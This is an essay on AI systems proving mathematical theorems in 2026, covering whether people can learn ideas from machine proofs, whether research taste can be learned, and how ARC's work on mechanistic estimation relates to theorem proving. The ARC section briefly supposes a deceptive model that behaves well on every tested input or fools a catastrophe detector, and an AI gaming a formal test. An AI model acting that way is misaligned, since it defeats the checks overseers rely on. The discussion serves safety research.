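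A formal proof may not preserve the experts' own argument. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it took a somewhat different route through the literature from the one Buzzard's team was following, so the team still has work to do. If a community's methods die out and a machine then proves its theorem another way, the new proof establishes the theorem without recovering those methods.

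### Explanations written by AI

AI systems can write explanations in addition to proofs, and they do it quickly. The first version of Rubinstein's guide, 164 pages long, appeared the day after Alpöge's release. A reader can also ask an AI system about any step she is stuck on, at any hour and without embarrassment, which gives her some of what Thurston valued in talking to an expert. A student could plausibly learn the classification this way after the last specialist has retired.

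She would have to know whether the explanation was right, though. Takamatsu and colleagues mention one partial safeguard, a set of reading notes on the Riemann proof in which AI agents link each statement to the Lean theorem it describes, so that readers can look it up. But if the notes describe a lemma as central to the argument, readers can use the link to check that the lemma exists and what it states, but not whether it is central.

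Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown, thinks formal checking will never capture such judgements. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for *motivated explanations*, which mainly answer "how would you think of that?" Unlike a proof, which starts with definitions and must be correct throughout, a motivated explanation may introduce a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it is often best to start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. It should also make clear why the theorem was the right one to ask about.

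Sanderson concedes that the quality of an explanation is not a yes-or-no matter, and writes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". His rough test is to ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Timothy Gowers's platform for motivated proofs already turns part of this test into software, but so far only for fairly simple mathematics, and it leaves out why anyone would want the theorem. Sanderson is probably right about explanation as a whole, but parts of explanation may become checkable.

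His proposal would also change who does this work. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of introductions by experts, and said he probably wouldn't have had the chance without a Fields Medal. If careers keep depending on new theorems, mathematicians may leave the explaining to AI only because nobody rewards them for doing it.

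The AI-written guides explain the Riemann and resolution proofs, but their makers have not measured what readers learn from them. A mathematician can read a long document of correct statements and still be unable to do anything new. Cases where people went on to use ideas from AI proofs are better evidence that people can get ideas out of them.

### AI proofs that people have worked through

One of OpenAI's October results was the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it only requires the zeros to stay some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Human experts understood the proof within two weeks and were surprised that it introduced no new concepts, relying instead on hidden connections between old ones. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander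 Dunn, who had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

In August Claude had produced a smaller result while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. It showed that at least two-thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of five-twelfths. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check its findings. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work and related it to earlier results. They also rederived the argument independently, which comes close to meeting Buzzard's standard.

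The most informative case comes from percolation theory. The theory studies an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is present with probability p. Below some critical value of p, every connected cluster is finite, and above it an infinite cluster is certain to appear. Mathematicians believed that no infinite cluster exists exactly at the critical value, but had not proved this in dimensions three to ten. On 28 August an Anthropic employee with no published work in the field posted a Lean proof and a summary, both written by Claude.

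Ahmed Bou-Rabee of the University of Pennsylvania used language models to study the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in one day he modified it to cover grids in which the points, not the links, are present or absent at random. He called the proof technically brilliant but without substantial new ideas. He thought the breakthrough came in 2024, when Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan showed that the conjecture would follow from a fairly simple inequality. Claude proved the inequality. Kozma preferred to wait for a version written for people.

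Bou-Rabee clearly got something useful from the proof. But he had a summary as well as the code, already knew the paper that supplied the framework, and had language models to help with the changes, so it is hard to say how much of the understanding was his own. Dunn and Radziwiłł were similarly familiar with the ideas in the proof they unpacked. In all these cases, people digested an AI proof quickly when they already knew most of its ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on a much wider range of mathematics, which may be why nobody has done the same for it.

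### When a solution spoils a problem

A proof can also come too early to help its field much. Tao warned on 3 September that this might happen with the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, five days before OpenAI announced its result. The problem mattered for the ideas people would develop in solving it. Weather forecasting didn't depend on the answer, since engineers and scientists already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods. Tao had considered the problem a promising one for AI tools, which would help solve it and prepare the next advances. He now thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem as a source of further progress.

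Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal for work in probability, had made a similar point a few days earlier, in an essay published two days after Claude's proof quietly appeared online. He spent years on the percolation conjecture without proving it, but his failed attempts produced dozens of ideas that he later used elsewhere.

Mathematicians can still work on a solved problem, but few will spend years on it when the answer is known, much as students left foliations once they heard that Thurston was finishing off the subject. Studying Claude's proof also wouldn't give them what Duminil-Copin got from failing, because his useful ideas came from approaches that didn't work, which a finished proof doesn't need to include.

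Work on Navier–Stokes continued after OpenAI's announcement, which offers Tao some comfort. OpenAI's solution used an outside force, and within eleven weeks Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved breakdown without one. But they too relied heavily on AI and followed a path that experts had expected, so their proof is better evidence that results kept coming than that people kept getting ideas from them.

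Whether a solved problem is spoiled depends partly on how well people can learn ideas from the solution. If an AI system could explain a proof well enough for readers to use its methods on other problems, they would miss what they would have learned from their own failed attempts, but they would gain the ideas in the proof.

### Recovering the ideas from code

The Riemann proof is a poor test of whether formal text is enough for understanding, because Alpöge described the central analogy in his note and people can ask him about the rest. The anonymous proof of resolution of singularities is a better test. If its author stays silent, and geometers find a new idea in the 4.5 million lines and use it to prove something else, the idea must have come from the code. They can already start with the five PDF files.

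A controlled version would need several Lean proofs that contain new ideas and have no published explanation. Researchers would remove the comments and replace the names of lemmas with arbitrary labels, since a name like `multiplicity_bound` reveals part of the argument. An AI system would then write an exposition from the code. Specialists would each study one of three texts: this exposition, an account by whoever found the proof, or an exposition the AI wrote from the theorem's statement alone. A month later, without notes or AI help, they would reconstruct the argument for a colleague and try to prove a related theorem that needed the same idea.

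Understanding would be recoverable from formal text if specialists who read the exposition written from the code did about as well as those who read the discoverer's account, and clearly better than those whose text was written from the statement alone. Without that last comparison, the AI might be explaining what it already knew from the literature. If the readers could reconstruct the proof but not extend it, they would have learned it without understanding it.

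Even if the experiment succeeded with specialists, it would not resolve Steingart's worry about the classification, because specialists bring a lot of background knowledge to whatever they read. To address that worry, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with able newcomers who had never worked with anyone in the field. If the newcomers could also prove the related theorem, a subject could survive after its last expert died.

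## Whether the choice of problems and concepts can be learned

People posed nearly all the questions that AI systems answered in 2026, from the Riemann hypothesis to the problems in First Proof. Deciding what to ask takes *research taste*, the judgement about which problems, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing.

Mathematicians exercise taste when they choose problems, propose conjectures and introduce concepts. Choosing a problem can mean spending a year on one open question instead of another. Conjectures are statements that mathematicians can't yet prove but think are true and worth proving. An example of introducing a concept is giving the name "prime" to whole numbers with exactly two divisors, which thousands of theorems now mention. Olympiads and lists of open problems don't test any of these skills, because people have already done that part of the work. A system that solved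 every problem on a list might still be unable to choose problems for the next one.

### AM and its written rules

Henri Poincaré thought that mathematicians choose among possible ideas by rules that they feel but can hardly ever state. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, tried to state some of them. *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1976) describes the resulting program, AM, which used many rules of thumb to develop new concepts.

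AM started with about 250 rules and 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists and unions. These concepts did not include numbers. Each concept had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which AM adjusted as it ran. The rules generated tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, along with reasons for doing them. AM ranked the tasks by those reasons and by the worth of the concepts involved, then did the top one. Under one rule, if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined a new concept for the overlap.

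In its best run, AM found very few examples of equal lists, so it loosened the definition and arrived at lists of the same size. Following another rule, it looked for a standard form and replaced every element of a list with the letter T, so all lists of three things became the same list of three Ts. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Joining two of them gave addition, and further steps gave multiplication. AM then ran multiplication backwards to find a number's divisors, and sorted numbers by how many they had. It found no number with zero divisors and only one with a single divisor, the number 1, so it lowered the worth of both classes. The numbers it found with three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, were all squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. Because of this coincidence, AM raised the worth of the classes with two and three divisors, and so began to focus on primes,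 the numbers with exactly two. It then found that every number it tried was a product of primes in just one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lenat estimated that a typical run produced about 25 very good concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 bad ones. When he gave all the initial concepts the same worth score, AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. When he also made it pick tasks at random and never discard any, it slowed down at least a hundredfold. AM could therefore recover from bad initial scores, but it needed some way of choosing tasks.

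AM also needed Lenat's help, and during that run it prompted him for better ways to compute square roots and divisors. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, adds that AM had found only a special kind of list, which Lenat connected with numbers when he named it. The rule behind this step worked only once. It could recognize only a few simple ways of changing a list, such as adding or reordering elements, and it had nothing more to apply to in a list of identical Ts. AM therefore could not repeat the step to get from whole numbers to fractions, for example.

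AM eventually stopped producing good ideas, so Lenat tried to make its successor, Eurisko, discover new rules of thumb as well. This proved much harder than he expected, and it changed his mind about why AM had worked. *EURISKO* explains that AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by editing the code. For example, a program that multiplies two numbers can be changed to compute squares by giving it the same number twice. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that many small edits like this produce something a mathematician would recognize. The same edits to a rule of thumb nearly always produced nonsense, until Lenat designed a new language in which small changes to a rule made sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown were still asking where the meaning of such concepts "really resides".

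On this account, much of AM's skill at choosing concepts came from its programming language rather than from its rules about what was interesting. This partly supports the convention view, because people had also written down the language. But they had designed it for one kind of subject, and someone had to build a new language when the subject changed.

### Learning the scoring rules

Programmers can also have a machine find the scoring rules. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, an environment in which a program constructs definitions and conjectures step by step, much as AM did. A language model wrote short programs that scored how interesting each new concept was. An evolutionary procedure kept the scoring programs that led to the best discoveries, and the model then wrote variations on them.

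A discovery counted if it matched one of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. Each attempt lasted 60 seconds and started with a few basic notions, including addition, multiplication and divisibility. Random choices found 4.4 of the 180 on average, and the best scoring rule from an older hand-written system found 8.6. That rule preferred concepts that took few steps to build. Programs that GPT-4o wrote without feedback averaged 6.5. The best evolved programs found between 22 and 24.

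The evolved programs are readable, which makes the convention view and the learning view harder to separate. The machine learned what to look for by trial and reward, and people could then read what it had learned. One part of a program, for example, favoured concepts built using a variety of steps. The programs also had obvious faults. They overrated equality, which led to many empty statements, and by the time they found primes they had accumulated so many other concepts that they could do little with primes. The model that wrote them, GPT-4o-mini, was far weaker than those of late 2026.

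The programs' reward came from a textbook, which is a harder limitation to remove. They learned to find concepts that mathematicians had already selected after centuries of trying out others, and no textbook lists the concepts that mathematicians will want next.

### Do models find the same problems interesting?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to rate school competition problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. They compared the average rating of each of 18 problems with ratings from 12 language models. The models' averages accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages. When they split the human group in half, one half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

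This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Eighteen problems is a small sample, and one of them, the sum 28 + 13, was included as a dull example. A few such extremes can make two sets of ratings look alike. The models also seemed to judge interest differently from people. Difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each reasoning model's interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for each person's.

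Models' ratings agreed less with people's when models had written the problems. After the researchers removed the invalid problems, thirty new participants rated the rest without knowing where they came from. They gave average scores of about 60, so they found many of the problems reasonably interesting. But even the best model's ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings, a result that could easily be due to chance. A model would need this kind of judgement to pose problems and choose the best ones itself. The study also included 48 olympiad competitors but no research mathematicians, whose taste might differ from that of either group.

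Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, got closer to professional taste by looking at which theorems mathematicians single out. Mathlib's contributors list some as the main results of a file, and others appear on lists such as "100 theorems" or have names, like the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gangloff tested whether a simple formula could predict these choices from features such as the lengths of the statement and proof. He also asked a 2024 language model to rate the theorems from their statements alone. The figures below show how often each method ranked a theorem that people had singled out above one from the same subfield that they hadn't, where guessing would score 50%.

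| Method | Main results of a file | Theorems on lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Both together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The formula gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements and drew on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields. A single set of weights worked almost as well for all three groups as separate weights did. Separate weights for algebra, probability and the other subfields were also unnecessary, although individual authors had small, stable preferences. So mathematicians share much of their taste in theorems, and a short formula can capture part of it.

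But someone had already judged each of these theorems worth including in mathlib. A mathematician who proposes a conjecture has to choose among countless statements that nobody has screened. For example, "Every multiple of 6 is the sum of two primes" is a special case of Goldbach's conjecture and would be an odd conjecture on its own. Gangloff tested this kind of choice by having a language model write duller variants of 1,467 theorems. With the trivial variants removed, the formula ranked the real theorem first in 62% of cases and the language model did so in 45%, while random guessing would have done so in 26%.

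The formula's success depended on a measure of how expected each statement was, given the text before it in the file. Whoever wrote that text knew which theorem was coming, so the text could hint at it. Without this measure, the formula identified the real theorem only 33% of the time, compared with 21% by chance, and even that small advantage mostly disappeared on new kinds of variant. The formula could distinguish an important theorem from a routine lemma, but it couldn't explain why mathematicians had stated the theorem in one form rather than another.

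### Conjectures and concepts that people have taken up

Mathematicians have worked on conjectures from computer programs since the 1980s. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention Graffiti, which proposed relations between numerical properties of graphs after comparing them on many examples. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points of a connected graph, counted in links along the shortest route, is never more than the largest number of points one can choose with no two of them linked. For three points linked in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the largest number is 2, since one can choose the two end points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

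Making conjectures is probably the easiest part of taste to automate, because a program can discard most of the bad ones by testing them on examples. The conjectures that pass aren't necessarily interesting, though, and people had chosen the properties that Graffiti compared. In a 2021 DeepMind project, a neural network learned to predict one property of knots from several others, and mathematicians studied the pattern, wrote a conjecture themselves and proved a corrected version of it.

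AI-made concepts are harder to assess. Nearly all the good concepts AM found were already known. Claude's chain of theta lifts, in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a much stronger candidate for a valuable new concept. But a concept becomes established in mathematics when people use it beyond its original purpose, and they have barely begun to understand this one.

### How mathematicians divide the work

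Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité who uses language models a great deal, hasn't seen much evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results a paper should be organized around. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says he asks them to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, look for counterexamples and prove things, and he sees no reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. When an argument looks promising, he has two or three other models look for mistakes before he reads it critically himself. He finds the models' writing poor because they spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing.

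Idrissi acknowledges that this is one person's experience. It is consistent with Gangloff's finding that a language model, choosing between a result stated in a paper's introduction and another from the same paper, picked the right one about 67% of the time. Mathematicians had already decided what to prove in those papers and how to fit it together, and Idrissi finds models bad at those decisions.

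*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey about formalization. Of the 27 respondents who gave a usable answer about how they wanted to work with AI, 18 wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, 11 mentioned using it to find proofs, and four never wanted to use it. The researchers also watched seven people formalize problems with and without AI tools, and five did most of the work themselves even when they had the tools.

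These answers are about preference more than ability. Someone may want to choose a project's direction because she distrusts the machine's choice, enjoys choosing, or thinks people should choose. At the time, respondents most often complained that AI tools were unreliable. The survey was also done before AI agents that can carry out a whole formalization became popular, so some respondents might now hand over more of the work to AI.

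### Verdicts that come late and change

AlphaProof could use Lean to check a proof attempt immediately, but it takes much longer to see whether a concept is useful. Decades passed before people formalizing analysis found out how useful Bourbaki's filters were, and mathlib's contributors took about five years to arrive at a better definition of a graph. A system trained on mathlib reviewers' decisions in 2021 would have learned that the old definition was good.

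The verdict on a definition also depends on what other people do. A good definition can go unused because its author is unknown or because the problems it would help with are unfashionable. When a definition succeeds, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the definition and how much to the people who built on it. A training program can't separate the two by rerunning the history of a subject many times.

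One can reply that mathematicians show their judgments in measurable ways when they cite results, reuse them in libraries, and adopt concepts that make proofs shorter. If these choices reflect taste closely enough, a machine could train on them even if no one has explained what makes a concept good.

Gangloff tested two of these signals. For theorems in mathlib, knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the formula's predictions. That makes sense, because proofs constantly use facts like x + 0 = x that nobody finds interesting, while very few use Fermat's Last Theorem. Citations were hard to predict. Given two results from the same paper, only one of which later papers cited, the formula and the language model together picked the cited one 60% of the time. Knowing whether each result appeared in the introduction and whether the authors called it a theorem or a lemma gave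 about 62%. That figure may partly reflect the authors' influence, since people are more likely to cite results they see in an introduction.

Later use was the best available signal for definitions. It was right 68% of the time about which ones mathlib's contributors had listed as main definitions, compared with 61% for features of the definition itself and 55% for the language model. But nothing about a definition's form predicted how much people would later use it. So reuse is most informative about concepts, which also take the longest to be reused. The language model dated from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

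Shorter proofs are an attractive signal because a computer can measure them. Suppose a definition and its basic lemmas take 200 lines, and the definition saves five lines in every proof that uses it. The definition makes the library longer overall until 40 proofs have used it, and shorter after that. Judged by length, the same definition looks like a waste at first and a good idea later, and how soon that changes depends on which theorems people decide to prove.

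An AI system that proves theorems quickly could shorten the wait to days. Researchers could give a prover a fixed set of open statements, with and without a new definition, and see how many more it proved with the definition for the same money. But people would still have chosen the statements, and a definition that helps a machine search might not help a person think. If the system chose the statements too, it could earn a high score by filling a library with theorems that used its own definitions. Idrissi mentions that Tao sees a broader version of this problem in mathematics as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

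### A blind comparison

Researchers could quickly test a model's taste by training it only on texts written before 2005, showing it the definitions in that year's papers, including the many that nobody used again, and asking which would last. Gangloff did something similar with the lists of notable theorems kept alongside mathlib. A formula fitted to the lists at one date typically ranked the theorems added over the next two and a half years above 87% to 89% of the other unlisted theorems. But most of those additions were already standard theorems, so the test was more about predicting curators' habits than the direction of research. A test on old definitions would be harder, but it still couldn't assess concepts that nobody had thought of at the time.

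For that, researchers would need to follow new proposals over time. They could collect 60 problems, conjectures and new concepts with a suggested use: 20 from respected specialists, 20 from an AI system, and 20 from a simple program that generated candidates and ranked them by a written formula. An editor would rewrite them all in the same style. Sixty mathematicians who didn't know the sources would rate the proposals, and then each would draw one at random and work on it for three months, with the same AI tools as everyone else. If they chose their own, a proposal that attracted the best people would look better than it was. After five years, other specialists would judge what had come of each proposal, again without knowing its source.

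If the AI system's proposals turned out as well as the specialists', it would have learned from records to choose as well as they do. If the simple program's proposals did too, much of the specialists' taste could be written down. Results should be reported separately for problems, conjectures and concepts. With only 20 proposals from each source, the trial could detect only large differences. The first-day ratings would also be worth comparing with the judgements made five years later. If they hardly agreed, mathematicians would be poor judges of new proposals, and a machine trained to match their first impressions would have learned a poor guide to how proposals turn out.

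## Which parts of theoretical alignment research resemble theorem proving

Theoretical alignment researchers start with a worry about how an AI system might behave and hope to finish with a theorem that helps someone build a safer one. The AI systems that settled Erdős problems and OEIS conjectures did only the middle part of this work, which is proving or disproving a given statement. Other people had already stated the questions formally, and nobody needed to argue that the answers applied to an AI system.

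The whole job has roughly five steps, and different things check each of them.

| Step | What checks it | What an AI prover can do |
|---|---|---|
| State a worry in words | Argument, and evidence from existing AI systems | Very little |
| Propose a definition that captures the worry | People who know what the definition is for | Prove that the definition has consequences nobody wanted |
| Make a conjecture that uses the definition | Small cases and examples | Refute false versions quickly |
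| Prove or refute the conjecture | The kernel of a proof assistant | All of it, when it succeeds |
| Argue that the theorem bears on real AI systems | Experiments, as far as they reach | Prove the theorem under weaker assumptions |

Researchers rarely go through the steps once and in order. When they find a counterexample, it may show that the conjecture was too ambitious, that the definition was wrong, or that the original worry was confused, and they have to work out which.

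### A worry about rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has worked through the first four steps and part of the fifth for one worry. The worry is that a model could behave well in every test and still do something catastrophic on an input so rare that no test includes it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for preventing this. Engineers build a catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 if the model has done something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They search for the kinds of input most likely to lead to a 1, and train the model to make that output less likely. A clever enough model might fool the detector, a problem ARC has separate ideas about. It is also hard to measure the probability of a catastrophe. If one happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, engineers who run the model on random inputs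 will need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once.

Knowing how the model works could make most of those runs unnecessary. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition takes about a million runs, so this estimate needs about three million runs instead of 10¹⁸.

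Real networks have much more complicated structure, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. ARC imagines an explanation in some formal language, perhaps as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable. A program would use this explanation to calculate the estimate.

No theorem could show that this is the right thing to worry about. If someone thought models will fail often and visibly, or that the detector is the real problem, ARC could answer only with arguments and evidence about how AI systems behave.

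### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned the worry into the *matching sampling principle*, which compares two ways of predicting what a network does on average: running it on random inputs (sampling) and working the answer out from the network's structure.

Let M be a type of network and θ its weights. The output M(c, x) depends on a context c and on the rest of the input, x. An estimator G has to estimate the average output over random x. It receives θ, c, an explanation π of the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights, such that for every ε above 0:

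1. G takes at most as long as about 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. G is as accurate as sampling, on average over random contexts:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

3. G is *mechanistic*.

E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.1, for example, G gets as much time as 100 runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error may be at most 0.0025, a typical error of about 0.05.

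Sampling meets the first two conditions on average over its random choices, so without the third condition the principle would be true but useless. The principle is interesting only because of the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define.

ARC explains "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose an explanation of a network suggests that its average output is 0 and gives no other information. Someone runs the network on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed outputs but has no structural information linking them to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that some short explanation shows why, and the estimator is allowed to return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

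Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, states the rule more generally in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), writing that one must never assume that behaviour one hasn't seen looks like behaviour one has seen, "for any object". The rule covers the network's output, single neurons, and anything an estimator constructs from the network. A deceptive model could exploit that assumption by behaving well on every input its developers try. Winer warns that his readers still won't have a complete sense of the concept.

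The first version of the principle had no contexts, so the network had only one average output, and the explanation could simply state it. The estimator would then copy the answer without using any structure. ARC added the random context c to prevent this. A short explanation can't list the answers for an enormous number of contexts, so it has to contain something more general.

An AI prover could have found that flaw. Given the first version to prove without the word "mechanistic", it would presumably have produced a two-line proof in which π is the answer. But a reader would still have had to see that this was cheating, and adding contexts was a new idea about what it means to understand a network.

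The amended principle also has a practical weakness, because it guarantees only that a good explanation exists. ARC therefore has another version in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes no longer than training, up to a constant factor. If it took exactly as long, building the explanation would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

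### Why ARC expects the principle to hold

ARC believes the principle mainly because unlikely patterns usually have causes. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits of input and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and the difference is too large to be an accident. A sampler would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs, but a mechanistic estimator needs an explanation for it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which creates correlations that the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination.

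In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made part of this belief into a precise conjecture, the *computational no-coincidence* conjecture. ARC took the idea from an essay in which Timothy Gowers asks why mathematicians believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, they expect each digit to appear equally often in the decimal expansion of pi, because they see no reason for some digits to appear more often than others. Roughly, ARC's conjecture is that if a circuit has a certain property that random circuits almost never have, then some short piece of advice lets a program recognize the circuit as special. ARC's confidence in its programme rests partly on this conjecture. The conjecture contains no undefined words, so an AI prover could work on it directly.

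### What people have proved

ARC has proved special cases of the matching sampling principle for several kinds of random problem. In one, the task is to estimate how likely a random direction in a space of many dimensions is to lie within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions. If the k directions were exactly perpendicular to one another, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ. Random directions are slightly off perpendicular, so the estimator has to work out how much this changes the probability.

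The estimator from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts with the constant function 1. For each direction in turn, it multiplies the current function by a function that equals 1 within 90 degrees of that direction and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial. After the last direction, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. It never tries a random direction. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies similar methods to other problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

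Results about neural networks came next. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of layers of neurons, with weights chosen at random. The method, called *cumulant propagation*, starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate approximate means, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer in turn, up to the output. To reach an error of about ε in a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's estimator takes time proportional to n/ε². For a given number of layers, the estimator is therefore faster than sampling once the layers are wide enough.

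The proof does not show how wide a network must be for the result to hold, so ARC also ran experiments. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its best estimators beat sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of about ten million. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation. They also did well on rare events, the original worry. With as much computation as N samples would take, the estimator sometimes got within 30% of the right probability for events that happen once in 100N runs. N samples would probably include no such event.

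### The stronger conjecture and its counterexample

ARC then tried to get rid of the undefined word. The squared error of sampling after N runs is the variance divided by N. If one adds up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total is

variance × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling, by enough to keep this total finite. The improvement could be very small. Errors that shrink like 1/(N(log N)²) would do.

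The conjecture mattered because sampling fails this test. Researchers might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by looking for estimators that pass it, without having to define "mechanistic". AI systems are much better at working towards a purely formal goal like this one than towards an informal idea.

The conjecture turned out to be too strong. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample as part of a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. ARC had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to release a paper. It checked the counterexample in Lean and released the paper largely unchanged, because the paper also contains estimators that pass the test for particular problems.

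The model did the fourth step and Lean accepted the counterexample, but people still had to decide what the result meant. They studied the counterexample until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle and did not just exploit careless wording. They also concluded that it does not refute the matching sampling principle itself. Strictly speaking, it refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator queries the computation. ARC considers the main version, which counts computing time, very likely false, but disproving it may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

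The conjecture had another weakness, which was apparent without a counterexample. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods run a computation on inputs that are spread out evenly instead of chosen at random. They often beat sampling by enough to pass ARC's test, but they aren't mechanistic, because they still rely on the assumption that the inputs tried are typical of the rest. So even if the conjecture had been true, an AI system searching for estimators that passed the test could have returned one that wasn't mechanistic. A prover can show that a quasi-Monte Carlo method passes, but recognizing that as a problem requires knowing what the test was for.

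Hilton and his coauthors estimate that they spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and they call this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. Hilton and his coauthors still sometimes find the test helpful as a goal for AI systems.

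### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has furthest to go on the last step, from theorem to real AI system. Its proved results are about networks with random weights, but the networks people use have been trained. Hilton compares the work to a proof by induction, which proves a base case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. Every network starts out random, so random networks are part of the base case. The next part would be to keep the estimate accurate as a network trains, which ARC expects to be much harder. By late 2025, it had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights.

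Winer says the plan also needs a way to spot structure as training adds it to the network and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator also has to handle the questions people really ask a chatbot, which no formula describes, rather than random bits. Finally, the plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs by how good they are, so that engineers have something to align the model to.

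Writing down that function raises all the same difficulties as the definition step. A theorem could guarantee that a model almost never sets off a detector, but the guarantee would not cover bad behavior that the detector misses.

Experiments can check parts of this step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, to show that a network can be trained on calculated estimates instead of samples. The method worked but did not beat ordinary training. ARC has also set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimators for random networks. The contest is possible because a program can measure an estimator's error and running time. AI systems could therefore learn this part of the work from scored attempts, as AlphaProof learned to prove theorems.

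Winer also points out that the work is easy to divide. One academic can extend the results to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, while another works on a problem from physics. Such tasks would suit AI provers too, as long as someone can tell whether the estimators they find are mechanistic. ARC's researchers say they have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic. That works for a small group whose members talk every day, but an AI system working through hundreds of cases would need to learn those opinions or ask the researchers.

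### Hironaka's theorem in Lean

Other theorists have used AI to build up the mathematics their field depends on. In the clearest case, the nonprofit Resolution announced in October 2026 a Lean proof of Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities.

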